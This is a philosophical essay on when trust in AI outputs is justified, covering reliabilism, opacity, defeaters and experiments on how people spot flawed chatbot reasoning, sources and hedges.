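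The researchers tested which kind of agreement people want. They asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to fill in a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, they had to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare a presentation. If a participant ranked kindness above achievement, the researchers assumed that her values favoured the party. Three chatbots then advised her. One recommended the party because going would show that she cared. Another recommended it because going would show competence and improve her reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend includes not wearing oneself out. Participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision.

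| Chatbot | Decision fits the participant's values | Reasons fit the participant's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Decision-aligned | Yes | No | 29% |
| Reason-aligned | No | Yes | 40% |

The reason-aligned chatbot's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. The fully aligned and decision-aligned chatbots always recommended the same option and differed only in their reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. Sharing a participant's values therefore seems to have helped only the chatbot that disagreed with her, so the result does not show that people care more about an adviser's reasons than about its decisions. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear the case for the other option in terms they accept. The study had no chatbot that differed from participants in both its reasons and its decisions,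 so it cannot show whether such a chatbot would have been as popular as the reason-aligned one. Some participants may also have preferred the option that the questionnaire counted against their values.

Next, participants considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, without seeing how the chatbots would handle them. They could choose a chatbot or refuse all three. The reason-aligned chatbot lost its lead, and participants did not reliably favor any of the three. They refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about letting one draft a message for them to review, and 38% of choices about letting one act for them. The choices about consulting and acting concerned the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the gap between 12% and 38%.

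All these choices were hypothetical, and they measure preference, not whether trust would be justified. But the growing reluctance makes sense if people want a chance to catch mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can compare it with what she knows before acting on it, but if she lets the chatbot act for her, she may find out about a defeater only afterwards.

### Reasoning better by reasoning differently

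A system that had to reason like a doctor might miss whatever doctors miss. Suppose a third scanning system detects tumours from a faint texture that no radiologist has noticed, and finds some that the shape system overlooks. Patients would die if hospitals insisted on the familiar method. Keswani and colleagues accept that an AI system with a different approach can catch errors that people miss, but they note that studies have found mixed results on whether people and AI systems do better together. They also argue that, in principle, cognitive alignment need not reduce accuracy. Even so, a hospital may have to choose between a familiar system and a more accurate unfamiliar one.

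The objection counts against requiring human-like reasoning, but not against execution alignment, which requires a system to reach its outputs as it ought to. The texture is a good basis for a verdict if tumours cause it. The mark is a bad basis because it has nothing to do with tumours, and it would be just as bad if every radiologist used it.

The texture system does make defeaters harder for the doctor to recognise. She knows what can disguise a tumour's shape, but she can't guess whether a particular dye alters the texture. She could still trust the system responsibly if testers worked out when not to use it and gave her a list of those conditions. She would have to follow the list, but she wouldn't need to understand the reasoning behind the system's verdicts. This solution is limited because the list would cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test.

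Better explanations may not remove the need for such lists. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge, and finds that explainers who know more may struggle more to explain their insights, even when communication is perfect and both sides want the same thing. If this is right, users of more capable systems may depend more on other people to tell them when the systems fail.

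An unfamiliar method is sometimes no obstacle, because the user can check the result herself. If a chatbot gives Helen an argument whose premises she can verify and whose steps she can follow, it hardly matters whether the chatbot reached its conclusion that way. She believes the conclusion because of the argument and relies little on trust in the chatbot. The doctor can't check a scan verdict in this way, because it comes without such an argument.

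Some decisions have no clearly correct outcome to judge a system by. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If he had found the choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him and trust his judgment less. The paper argues that the same suspicion applies to AI agents that do not find hard choices hard. The argument relies on an intuition about people, and a machine might weigh every consideration properly without struggling. But when neither option is clearly right, a user has little to judge a system by except how it decides.

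### Noticing when good reasoning fails

Even a system that usually reasons well and reports its reasoning faithfully will sometimes make a mistake. Its reasoning then helps a user only if she can spot the mistake. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI model's verdict on one moral scenario, along with its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error.

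| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell when it should have, but a missing step lowered it by less than half a point. Trust was strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Confident wording made participants less likely to report errors but left their trust about the same. The researchers chose moral scenarios partly because readers can't easily check the verdicts, so people may do better with factual questions. But the researchers also asked outright about errors, so people may do worse when they read a chatbot's answer at home without that prompt.

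Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models. A doctor might see this error in a report that calls a growth a tumour because its edge is irregular. Each statement in the report could be true, and she might agree with the conclusion. To find the mistake, she would have to remember that the patient once had an operation there and that scar tissue can also have an irregular edge.

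## Whether proven reliability is enough when a system is opaque

A doctor who often misses the gaps in a system's reasoning might do better to ignore the reasoning and ask how often the system is right. Some philosophers think proven reliability is enough to justify belief in a system's outputs, even if nobody can say how the system produces them.

### Reliabilism about people and computers

*Process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Eyesight in good light is reliable, and wishful thinking is not. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable. Small children, for example, learn a great deal by looking without knowing how eyes work.

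Goldman, as quoted in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), requires that a reliable process produce true beliefs in actual situations and that it would also do so in relevant situations that did not arise. The system that used a scanner's mark to identify tumours was right about every scan, but it was never reliable if a new scanner was a relevant possibility.

AI systems are a hard case because most of them are *opaque*. Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. A mathematician can often survey every step of a proof. But Durán and Jongsma (2021) point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that if someone halted a large neural network partway through a calculation, no human could account for its state at that moment or predict its next one.

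Juan M. Durán and Nico Formanek proposed *computational reliabilism* in 2018 to deal with this. If a person's belief results from a reliable computational process, they hold, the belief is justified. They also require something that Goldman's theory does not, which is that people give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They name four sources of such reasons. For a system that predicts whether breast cancer will return, a hospital might use them like this:

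- *Verification and validation.* Engineers check that the program computes what they meant it to compute, and compare its predictions with what happened to past patients.
- *Robustness analysis.* They change the inputs or assumptions slightly and see whether the predictions hold steady.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful use.* They look at how similar systems have done elsewhere.
- *Expert knowledge.* Cancer specialists and statisticians judge whether the methods suit the task.

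None of this requires following the computation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls the theory externalist because the justification comes from outside the algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt call it a hybrid because it demands reasons, as internalists would.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace reliability. Suppose one program classifies moles and a second explains the classifications by the moles' size, shape and colour. The second program may be biased or leave out something important, so we need a reason to believe its explanations. If a third program explains the second, we need a reason to believe the third as well. Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this the transparency regress in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*.

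The regress is less damaging than it looks. Engineers could test an explaining program on simple models whose workings they already know, and some models have rules that people can read without one. But someone who accepts an explaining program because it passed such tests is also relying on a track record, so she can't object to track records in general.

### The comparison with medical instruments

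Few doctors could explain how an MRI scanner turns radio signals into a picture of a knee, but nobody thinks they should therefore stop using the pictures. If reliability is enough for the scanner, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for a program that reads the pictures. On Humphreys's account of instruments, which covers both, an instrument provides a basis for knowing a fact if its output accurately represents that fact and comes from a process that produces a high proportion of accurate outputs.

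One difference between the scanner and an opaque AI system is that somebody understands the scanner. Koskinen (2023) argues that scientists manage their dependence on one another through relationships of trust between responsible people, which their institutions help to control. If nobody fully understands an AI system, scientists cannot trace these relationships back to an expert who does, and Koskinen calls the resulting reliance blind. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. No researcher knows everything the system learned in training, but researchers can compare its predictions with shapes that laboratories have measured.

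An engineer's understanding of a scanner helps a doctor mainly because the engineer can tell her when the scanner will fail. Metal implants and patient movement, for example, distort the picture. She needs only a list of such conditions, as with the system that detected tumours by their texture. Engineers can work out much of that list in advance for a scanner, but testers have to find most of an opaque program's failures by trial. The comparison therefore supports using opaque systems whose failures people have mapped, but gives much less support to using those that have only a good average.

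### Systems that report their own reliability

Dorsch and Deroy think that users need AI systems that are reliable and that communicate how reliable they are, and that users do not need to be able to trust these systems in any moral sense. They model this on *metacognition*, the human ability to judge how good one's own information is and act accordingly. They limit the claim to machine learning systems trained on data with known right answers, so it does not cover much of what people ask chatbots.

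One measure they recommend is the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of a system's alarms that are correct) with *recall* (the share of real cases that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They cite findings that people calibrate their reliance better when they see such scores. But an F1 score can hide a weak spot, just as the chatbot's 96% average did. Suppose that cancer returns in 100 of a hospital's patients, and that the system raises 100 alarms, 80 of them correct. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If 25 of those 100 patients had a rare type of tumour, the system might have caught all 75 of the others but only 5 of the 25. A doctor who knew the score and had a patient with the rare type would be far too confident in a prediction that the cancer won't return.

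Scores also depend on who is being tested. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. They call it reliable but say nobody should trust its outputs, because a judge who used them to sentence people would violate those people's rights. Even its reliability is doubtful outside the test. If one person in 100 is a criminal and the network correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, only about 16% of the people it flags are criminals.

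A system could report its confidence in each prediction instead, which would help if the reports were accurate. But *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that neural networks for medical imaging tend to be overconfident, and that nobody can detect this from the output alone. The paper goes too far when it adds that a system which always gives a confident answer is, in a sense, unfalsifiable from the outside. A hospital can check whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, although a doctor can't check this from one prediction about one patient.

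Dorsch and Deroy's main example suggests that users need more than a reliability score. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool rates telephone reports of child mistreatment. A high enough rating makes an investigation mandatory, and otherwise a human screener decides. Screeners consider information the tool lacks, such as whether parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. In another case they describe, users came to regard a tool as unreliable because its rating seemed to change at random when they reran it on the same information. Those users had found an undercutting defeater without understanding the system or seeing a reliability score.

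### Rare errors that matter a great deal

Humphreys came to doubt that a high rate of success is enough. Suppose a face-recognition program identifies 9,999 suspects correctly and then wrongly identifies an innocent person. Its success rate is still 99.99%, but Humphreys argues that one error this serious can be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, finds this challenge compelling, especially where a court has no DNA evidence to compare with the program's answer.

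Durán's most instructive case is the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software included a module from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The module stored the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, and the value exceeded that limit. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket began to break up and destroyed itself.

Losing a rocket is serious, but we cannot infer from an error's severity how often it will recur. The explosion was a reason to distrust the module because it revealed a fault that would recur on any flight with similar speeds. A misidentified suspect might reveal a similar fault, for instance in how the program handles masks, or it might be an isolated error. If it is isolated, the program is as reliable as before, though its users may decide that even one such error in 10,000 is too many.

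Durán replies that such errors arise when one of the grounds for calling a system reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For Ariane 5, nobody had adequately verified that the old module suited the new rocket. Durán therefore looks for conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their judgement that a system is reliable, so he accepts, as a reliabilist, that a good record can be defeated.

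### The doctor and the breast cancer prediction

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a reliable system can still leave a doctor without knowledge. In their case, an opaque AI system predicts a patient's risk that her breast cancer will return, and her doctor believes the prediction. He has evidence that the system functions reliably. Their argument can be reconstructed in six steps:

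1. AI systems can malfunction.
2. Because the system is opaque, the doctor can't tell from its workings whether it is malfunctioning now.
3. He has no other way to check the prediction.
4. So, relative to his perspective, his belief could easily be false.
5. When the stakes are this high, he knows only if, relative to his perspective, his belief could not easily be false.
6. So he does not know, and if his belief is true, he is lucky.

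Schmidt and colleagues call their condition on knowledge *Safety\**. The stakes could also affect step 4 by making it right to treat less likely malfunctions as easy possibilities.

Step 3 matters more than step 2. The system's opacity would hardly matter if the doctor could order an independent test tomorrow, and transparency would not help him if he had no time to inspect the system. Waiting to see what happens to the patient would not help much either. If the system estimates her risk at 12% and her cancer returns, the estimate may still have been right. Only the outcomes of many patients could show that it was wrong.

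The argument, though, depends mostly on the phrase "relative to his perspective". Suppose the system malfunctions once in 10,000 predictions and is working normally today. The doctor's belief then passes the usual test, on which Suzy still knows that her object is red, because it could not easily have been false. It fails the test only if we count possibilities that he can't rule out. But his perspective includes the evidence of reliability, which makes a malfunction look unlikely to him too.

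Lotteries offer some support for Schmidt and colleagues. Someone with one of 10,000 tickets does not seem to know before the draw that hers will lose, although it almost certainly will. But she does seem to know that it lost after reading the result in a newspaper, even though newspapers occasionally misprint numbers. A prediction from a reliable system seems more like the newspaper report than the odds on the ticket, so step 4 needs a further argument.

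The reasoning also counts against trusting human specialists. Suppose the prediction comes from a pathologist. The doctor can't inspect her thoughts or repeat her work, she may be ill or using an outdated method, and the stakes are the same. Human specialists do sometimes fail unnoticed. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. If the possibility of an impostor is enough to rule out knowledge, then patients of real psychiatrists know very little of what they are told. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) makes a similar point about science, where some uncertainty remains even if humans do all the work, because induction can always go wrong.

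Schmidt and colleagues could reply that human failures are easier to detect. Lange lists incoherence, errors of logic and departures from a profession's standards as signs that an expert is unreliable. A pathologist who has had a stroke will probably not sound normal on the telephone, whereas a malfunctioning program may print its result in the usual format. This difference is real, but it concerns whether the doctor would learn of a defeater, and an opaque system with a good malfunction alarm could do better in that respect than a pathologist who hides her exhaustion.

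Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is only about knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient's risk is high may still be justified in thinking it very probably is, and in discussing treatment with her on that basis. Durán and Jongsma think that reliability justifies believing a medical system's output, but that physicians must still deliberate about what to do. Two women with the same predicted risk may reasonably choose different treatments.

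### Whether opacity is itself a defeater

A simpler objection to reliabilism is that a system's opacity undercuts all of its outputs. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out three problems that critics raise. They argue that clinicians who can't understand a system's reasoning are not justified in accepting its recommendations, can't detect bias or spurious reasoning behind a particular output, and can't rationally resolve disagreements with the system.

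The first problem looks weak on Simion's account, where a defeater has to lower the probability of the belief. Suppose a system was right about 95% of patients in a careful trial. It was just as opaque during the trial. Let T be the result of the trial and O the fact that the system is opaque. For a new patient like those in the trial,

Pr(the prediction is true | T & O) ≈ Pr(the prediction is true | T) ≈ 0.95

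Learning O would matter to a doctor who had assumed that experts had examined the system's reasoning. It could also matter if her patient was unlike those in the trial, because she could not tell whether the prediction relied on a feature in which they differed.

The other two problems are about defeaters that opacity may hide. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) point out in *Critical Engagement* that a hospital can partly address bias by comparing a system's recommendations for different groups with existing data. A doctor still can't tell from this whether bias affected the recommendation in front of her. If she disagrees with the recommendation, she can overrule it or accept it, but she can't find out whether she or the system overlooked something. Opacity is therefore seldom a defeater for a system well tested on similar cases. Its main drawback is that users find other defeaters late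 or not at all.

### Adding users, stakes and certifiers

Schmidt and Blatt keep the main idea of computational reliabilism but think its proponents ascribe reliability to the wrong thing. On their view, the whole process that leads to a person's belief must be reliable, including how she interprets the output. In one of their examples, a robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of an unreliable process for one user and a reliable one for another.

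Schmidt and Blatt's main case is KIARA, a research project on rescue robots for hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot draws a radiation map for its operator, who might be a police officer investigating a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory radiation may come from other sources. They say the officer needs to understand such limits and have "a trained ability to place trust and distrust accordingly".

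They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the stakes. Suppose it is Friday and you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays. You seem to know that the bank will be open tomorrow if a mistake would cost you only a small fine, but not if a mistake would be disastrous. Philosophers dispute whether stakes affect knowledge in this way. If stakes do, the officer needs a much more accurate process than someone using the same robot in a demonstration.

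Most users can't assess such a process, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify it for them, under public scrutiny. Certifiers would examine how people use the system as well as how the machine performs. Developers would have to give them a "construction model" listing the system's main elements, important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. The expanded theory therefore requires some transparency toward certifiers, though not toward every user.

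On the expanded theory, users must be sensitive to defeaters only when the system is not accurate enough without their help. Suppose the map is right about 990 rooms in 1,000 and wrong about ten that contain radioactive gas. An officer who always trusts the map is right 99% of the time, while a second officer, who recognises those ten rooms and distrusts the map there, makes no errors. Both officers are justified if the stakes require 99% accuracy, but only the second is justified if they require 99.9%.

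Lange warns that specialists who always defer to AI may lose the skill to check it. A hospital's overall process could then become less reliable even though its AI system had not changed.

### Adding a no-defeater clause

Reliabilists can require users to respond to defeaters however accurate the system is. Goldman added such a condition in 1979. Roughly, a belief from a reliable process is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led her to give the belief up. Reading the leaflet was such a process for Helen. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also allows for defeaters in its version of computational reliabilism, which holds that reliability gives people only "defeasible reasons" to use a system's outputs.

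As it stands, the clause requires only that no defeater be available, not that the user would respond to one. Polyanna meets this requirement because Erika is reliable and there happens to be no reason to doubt her. To exclude Polyanna, a reliabilist can appeal to Goldman's earlier requirement about situations that did not arise. If speakers like Erika are sometimes wrong, and there are usually warning signs when they are, then the situations in which they are wrong are relevant, and Polyanna would form false beliefs in them.

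Misleading defeaters are harder for reliabilism to handle. Someone who ignores an out-of-date notice above the chat window violates the clause, even though ignoring it leaves her with a true belief. A reliabilist can reply that heeding warnings is a reliable habit overall because most warnings are accurate, much as Lasonen-Aarnio judges people by their policies. This lets reliabilism account for nearly all of defeater sensitivity. The remaining dispute is whether sensitivity is valuable only because it generally leads to true beliefs, and the answer makes little difference to what users should do.

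Much depends on what counts as available. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI system helps decide how urgently patients need care. An update changes how the system handles elderly patients. Four days later a registrar, a doctor in specialist training, follows its advice to monitor a patient who should have gone to comprehensive care, and the patient deteriorates. The developer can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained the staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that the registrar knew enough about the change to act on it.

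Goldman's clause seems to leave the registrar's belief justified if she had no way to discover the change. A computational reliabilist could disagree, because the evidence of reliability concerned the earlier version. *Update Opacity* proposes that the developer must notify the hospital once the system's behaviour has changed by more than a set amount. The hospital would have to acknowledge the notice and inform staff in a form they have time to use. A registrar who received the notice and still followed the system as before would fail to satisfy Goldman's clause.

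### Engaging critically with a model's reasons

Lim and colleagues defend transparency without claiming that justified use of AI requires it. They argue that transparency lets doctors engage critically with a model, much as they would with a colleague who explained her opinion. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment, but the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She checks and finds that people of this ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. In a variant, the model has wrongly linked a condition to the patient's ethnicity, and the doctor spots the mistake.

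Lim and colleagues admit that in the first version, the patient would have done just as well if the doctor had deferred to an opaque model. The variant is the better argument for transparency, because in it the doctor finds the defeater by looking at the model's reasons.

This works only if the explanation is accurate. Lim and colleagues count a model as transparent only if people can read its workings directly or a second model describes them very closely. They leave open whether any such description is possible for the most accurate systems.

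Doctors also have to use the explanations well, and experiments have to test whether they do. Suppose a transparent model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, so a doctor who always follows it makes 50 errors. If the explanations help her catch 30 of those errors but also lead her to overrule 2% of the correct recommendations, she adds 19 errors and ends up with 39. If she overrules 4% of the correct recommendations, she ends up with 58 errors, more than if she had always followed the model. If she instead always followed an opaque model that was right about 970 patients, she would make 30 errors, fewer than in either case, without engaging with the model's reasoning.

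Lim and colleagues could accept these figures, since they say that greater accuracy may outweigh the value of transparency. They could add that a count of errors over 1,000 patients leaves out what doctors learn from a model. They cite research on cardiac arrest in which a model's use of creatinine, which doctors measure to check the kidneys, led to a new score for deciding which patients should get a particular treatment. Doctors can use such a score for patients who are never assessed with the model.

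## Noticing that a single answer should not be trusted

A system that is right about 970 patients in 1,000 is wrong about the other 30, and its average accuracy does not show which 30. To avoid acting on a wrong answer, a user needs some sign that it is faulty. Suppose a chatbot tells Helen that the cold remedy is safe with her blood-pressure tablets because its painkiller does not affect blood pressure. Six kinds of sign could defeat this answer.

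| Sign | Example | Type of defeater | What Helen needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with what she knows | She remembers her doctor warning her about this remedy | Rebutting | A memory she has reason to trust |
| A contradiction within the answer | One sentence lists one active ingredient and another lists two | Undercutting | Careful reading |
| A source that does not support the answer | The linked page is about another remedy, or warns against this one | Undercutting in the first case, rebutting in the second | To open the page and understand it |
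| Stated uncertainty | The chatbot adds that it is unsure about her tablets | Undercutting | Some idea whether it is wrong more often when it hedges |
| A different answer on asking again | The second time, it replies that the remedy is not safe | Mainly undercutting | To ask twice |
| A gap in the reasoning | It never mentions the remedy's decongestant, which can raise blood pressure | Undercutting | To know that this ingredient matters |

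Helen needs much more knowledge to notice some of these signs than others. Any attentive reader can catch a contradiction, but Helen can see the gap only if she knows something about cold remedies, and she asked the chatbot because she lacked that knowledge.

### Explanations that a user can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) compared 29 tasks from experiments on whether explanations help people notice an AI system's mistakes. Researchers hoped for *complementary performance*, in which a person with the system's advice does better than either would alone. In 21 of the tasks, people given explanations did not achieve it. In three others they did, but so did people who saw only the system's recommendations and confidence scores. Explanations seemed to make the difference in the remaining five. These were also the only tasks in which Fok judged that the explanation let people verify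 the answer.

Fok's clearest example is a system that reports a way through a maze and draws the route. Following the route takes moments, even if finding it would have taken much longer, so a user can catch a wrong one without solving the maze or knowing how the system chose it. Most of the explanations in the experiments did not let users check the answer like this. For example, a system that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend listed the facts that had most influenced its prediction, but the list did not help anyone find out whether he would. Fok concludes that for decisions like these it hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes how the system works.

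Even in a maze, such checks may work in only one direction. If the system reports that there is no way through, a drawing of one blocked route does not prove it. The theory also depends on a few successes and on how Fok sorted the tasks. Fok counts written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for a set of logic problems, though a patient reader might also check the steps of a logical argument.

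### When people could have checked

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. In a pilot study, fewer than half the people had got each question right. Participants saw answers from "Theta", a chatbot the researchers had made up. Theta was right about four of the eight questions, though nobody told participants this. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

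The last column below averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| Theta's answer came with | Participants agreed when Theta was right | Participants agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

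Someone who agreed with Theta every time would have scored 50%. People who saw bare answers did worse than that, because they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This was probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people guess wrong. When an answer conflicts with a user's belief, the belief itself may be mistaken, so on subjects full of popular mistakes the conflict will often be a misleading defeater.

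Explanations made people agree more, whether Theta was right or wrong. This is less surprising given that the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify the right and wrong answers separately, and it produced fluent reasons for both. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask further questions. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, but only 28% of the time when it explained its wrong answer. An explanation can therefore stop a user from asking the question that would have uncovered a defeater.

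Sources on their own lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but left them closed. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect how careful they were. Those who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer the other 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Leaving a link closed is a failure of access. If the page they opened contained the answer, people who still answered wrongly must have failed at recognition or revision.

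Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which the researchers had not planned. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. It then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. The contradiction undercuts the answer, and the figures, if they are right, also rebut it. Participants agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the other wrong answers that came with explanations. The difference was statistically significant, but with only three such answers, something else about those questions may have contributed. The difference is also small, given that a reader only had to compare two numbers.

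Some participants reacted to things that were not defeaters. Twenty-nine wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources, and 28 because it gave no explanation. Kim and colleagues had randomly assigned whether answers included these, so a missing source was no sign of a wrong answer. In ordinary use, a missing source might be a sign of error, if a chatbot that can't find a source is more likely to be guessing.

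### Putting the evidence beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as an AI system's verdicts, so people didn't have to follow a link away from what they were reading. They asked 208 people to assess the system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Participants could click to open either of two documents beside each verdict that the system had used. They could then use the verdict or say that they needed to do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and its certainty as a percentage.

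Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they withheld trust from about 27% of right verdicts and 64% of wrong ones. These rates roughly correspond to the measures *f* and *h* if a wrong verdict is treated as a defeater. When Kim and colleagues' participants had sources but no explanation, they also went against about 27% of right answers, but only 32% of wrong ones.

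The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions, and asking for more research is easier than committing to the opposite answer. Every group in the 2026 experiment had the documents, so the results cannot show how much the documents helped.

The type of explanation did not significantly affect which verdicts people used, but it did affect how many documents they opened. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the system more were less likely to say they had used the documents.

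Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the documents' sources so that participants' opinions of particular publishers would not affect the results. Some participants said this made the evidence hard to trust, and tried to guess its source from its format and language. They also tended to believe documents that contained statistics, though invented statistics might have convinced them just as well.

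These results support part of Fok's theory. Theta's explanations mostly gave people arguments for an answer but no easy way to check it, and they increased agreement with wrong answers. But most people did not use the links that made the answers checkable, and explanations that allow verification help only if users check the answers.

Fok's measure of success, complementary performance, depends on people's final decisions, so it also doesn't capture much of what undercutting defeaters do. A user who notices a contradiction and decides to wait may be responding as she should, but she gets no credit if the experiment makes her choose an answer. Participants who could ask for more research were able to respond to an undercutting defeater without claiming to know the answer.

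Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the experiment with documents, distinguishes three merits of an explanation. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, a plausible one makes sense to people, and a useful one helps them achieve their goals. An explanation can have one of these merits without the others. A system can explain its verdict by highlighting the words that most influenced it, but separate highlights do not show how a name in a claim matches the same name in a document. Prose can make that connection clear, though it may also be persuasive while misdescribing what the model did.

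Faithfulness matters most when the user can't check the answer itself, as Helen often can't. An explanation can then help her mainly by revealing a fault in how the chatbot reached its answer, and it has to be faithful to do that.

### Hedges and repeated questions

Each verdict in Warren and colleagues' experiment came with a percentage for the system's certainty. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the more certain verdicts were wrong as often as the less certain ones, which participants could not have known. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the others. This looks like a sensible response to an undercutting defeater, but certainty was no guide to the truth in this experiment. A user can't learn from a single answer whether a system's hedges are a better guide than these were.

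Telling people why the system was uncertain did not make them better at spotting wrong verdicts. One explanation concerned the claim that a windmill could turn until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The system judged the claim false with 31% certainty. Its explanation listed three overlaps between the claim and the evidence, one that had raised its certainty and two that had lowered it. A reader could understand this explanation and still not know what to do with the verdict. One participant complained that some explanations were contradictory and confusing.

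Tone can also affect how closely people check an answer. In the experiment on flawed moral reasoning, Park and colleagues randomly varied how confident the wording was, so confidence was no guide to whether the reasoning was sound. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording.

Asking again takes little effort, but people can misread the result. Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. They then had the same people try the questions again with follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people ended with the same answer they started with. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

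When a chatbot repeats an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on questions like Helen's, and that when asked again it repeats 98% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If Helen gets the same answer twice, she should be about 92% confident in it, hardly more than before. But if the second answer is different, her confidence in the first should fall to about 47%. So asking again is much more useful for finding a defeater than for reassurance.

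One of the 16 participants responded well when ChatGPT changed its answer. The original question was whether Tesla presented its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first gave 2008 as the year for the car, and later gave 2006. The participant noticed the change, spent three more rounds verifying individual facts, and reached the right answer.

### Why missing steps are hardest to notice

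Participants in Park and colleagues' study noticed missing steps far less often than contradictions or invented details. They failed to notice the error and relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, 14.5% with a contradiction and 13.0% with an invented detail. The researchers defined heavy reliance as rating agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7.

Dividing these figures by the share of errors that people missed shows where the difference comes from.

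| Error | Participants who missed it | Missed it and relied heavily | Relied heavily, among those who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 60.6% | 27.5% | 45% |
| Contradiction | 31.0% | 14.5% | 47% |
| Invented detail | 33.7% | 13.0% | 39% |

When people missed an error, its type made little difference to how much they relied on the model. Omitted steps did more damage than other errors mainly because people missed them more often.

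People who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12, close to the average for intact reasoning. The main difficulty therefore seems to have been noticing errors, since people who noticed one mostly trusted the model less. Causation may also run the other way, because the researchers could not control who noticed an error, and people who disliked a verdict may have looked harder for flaws in the reasoning.

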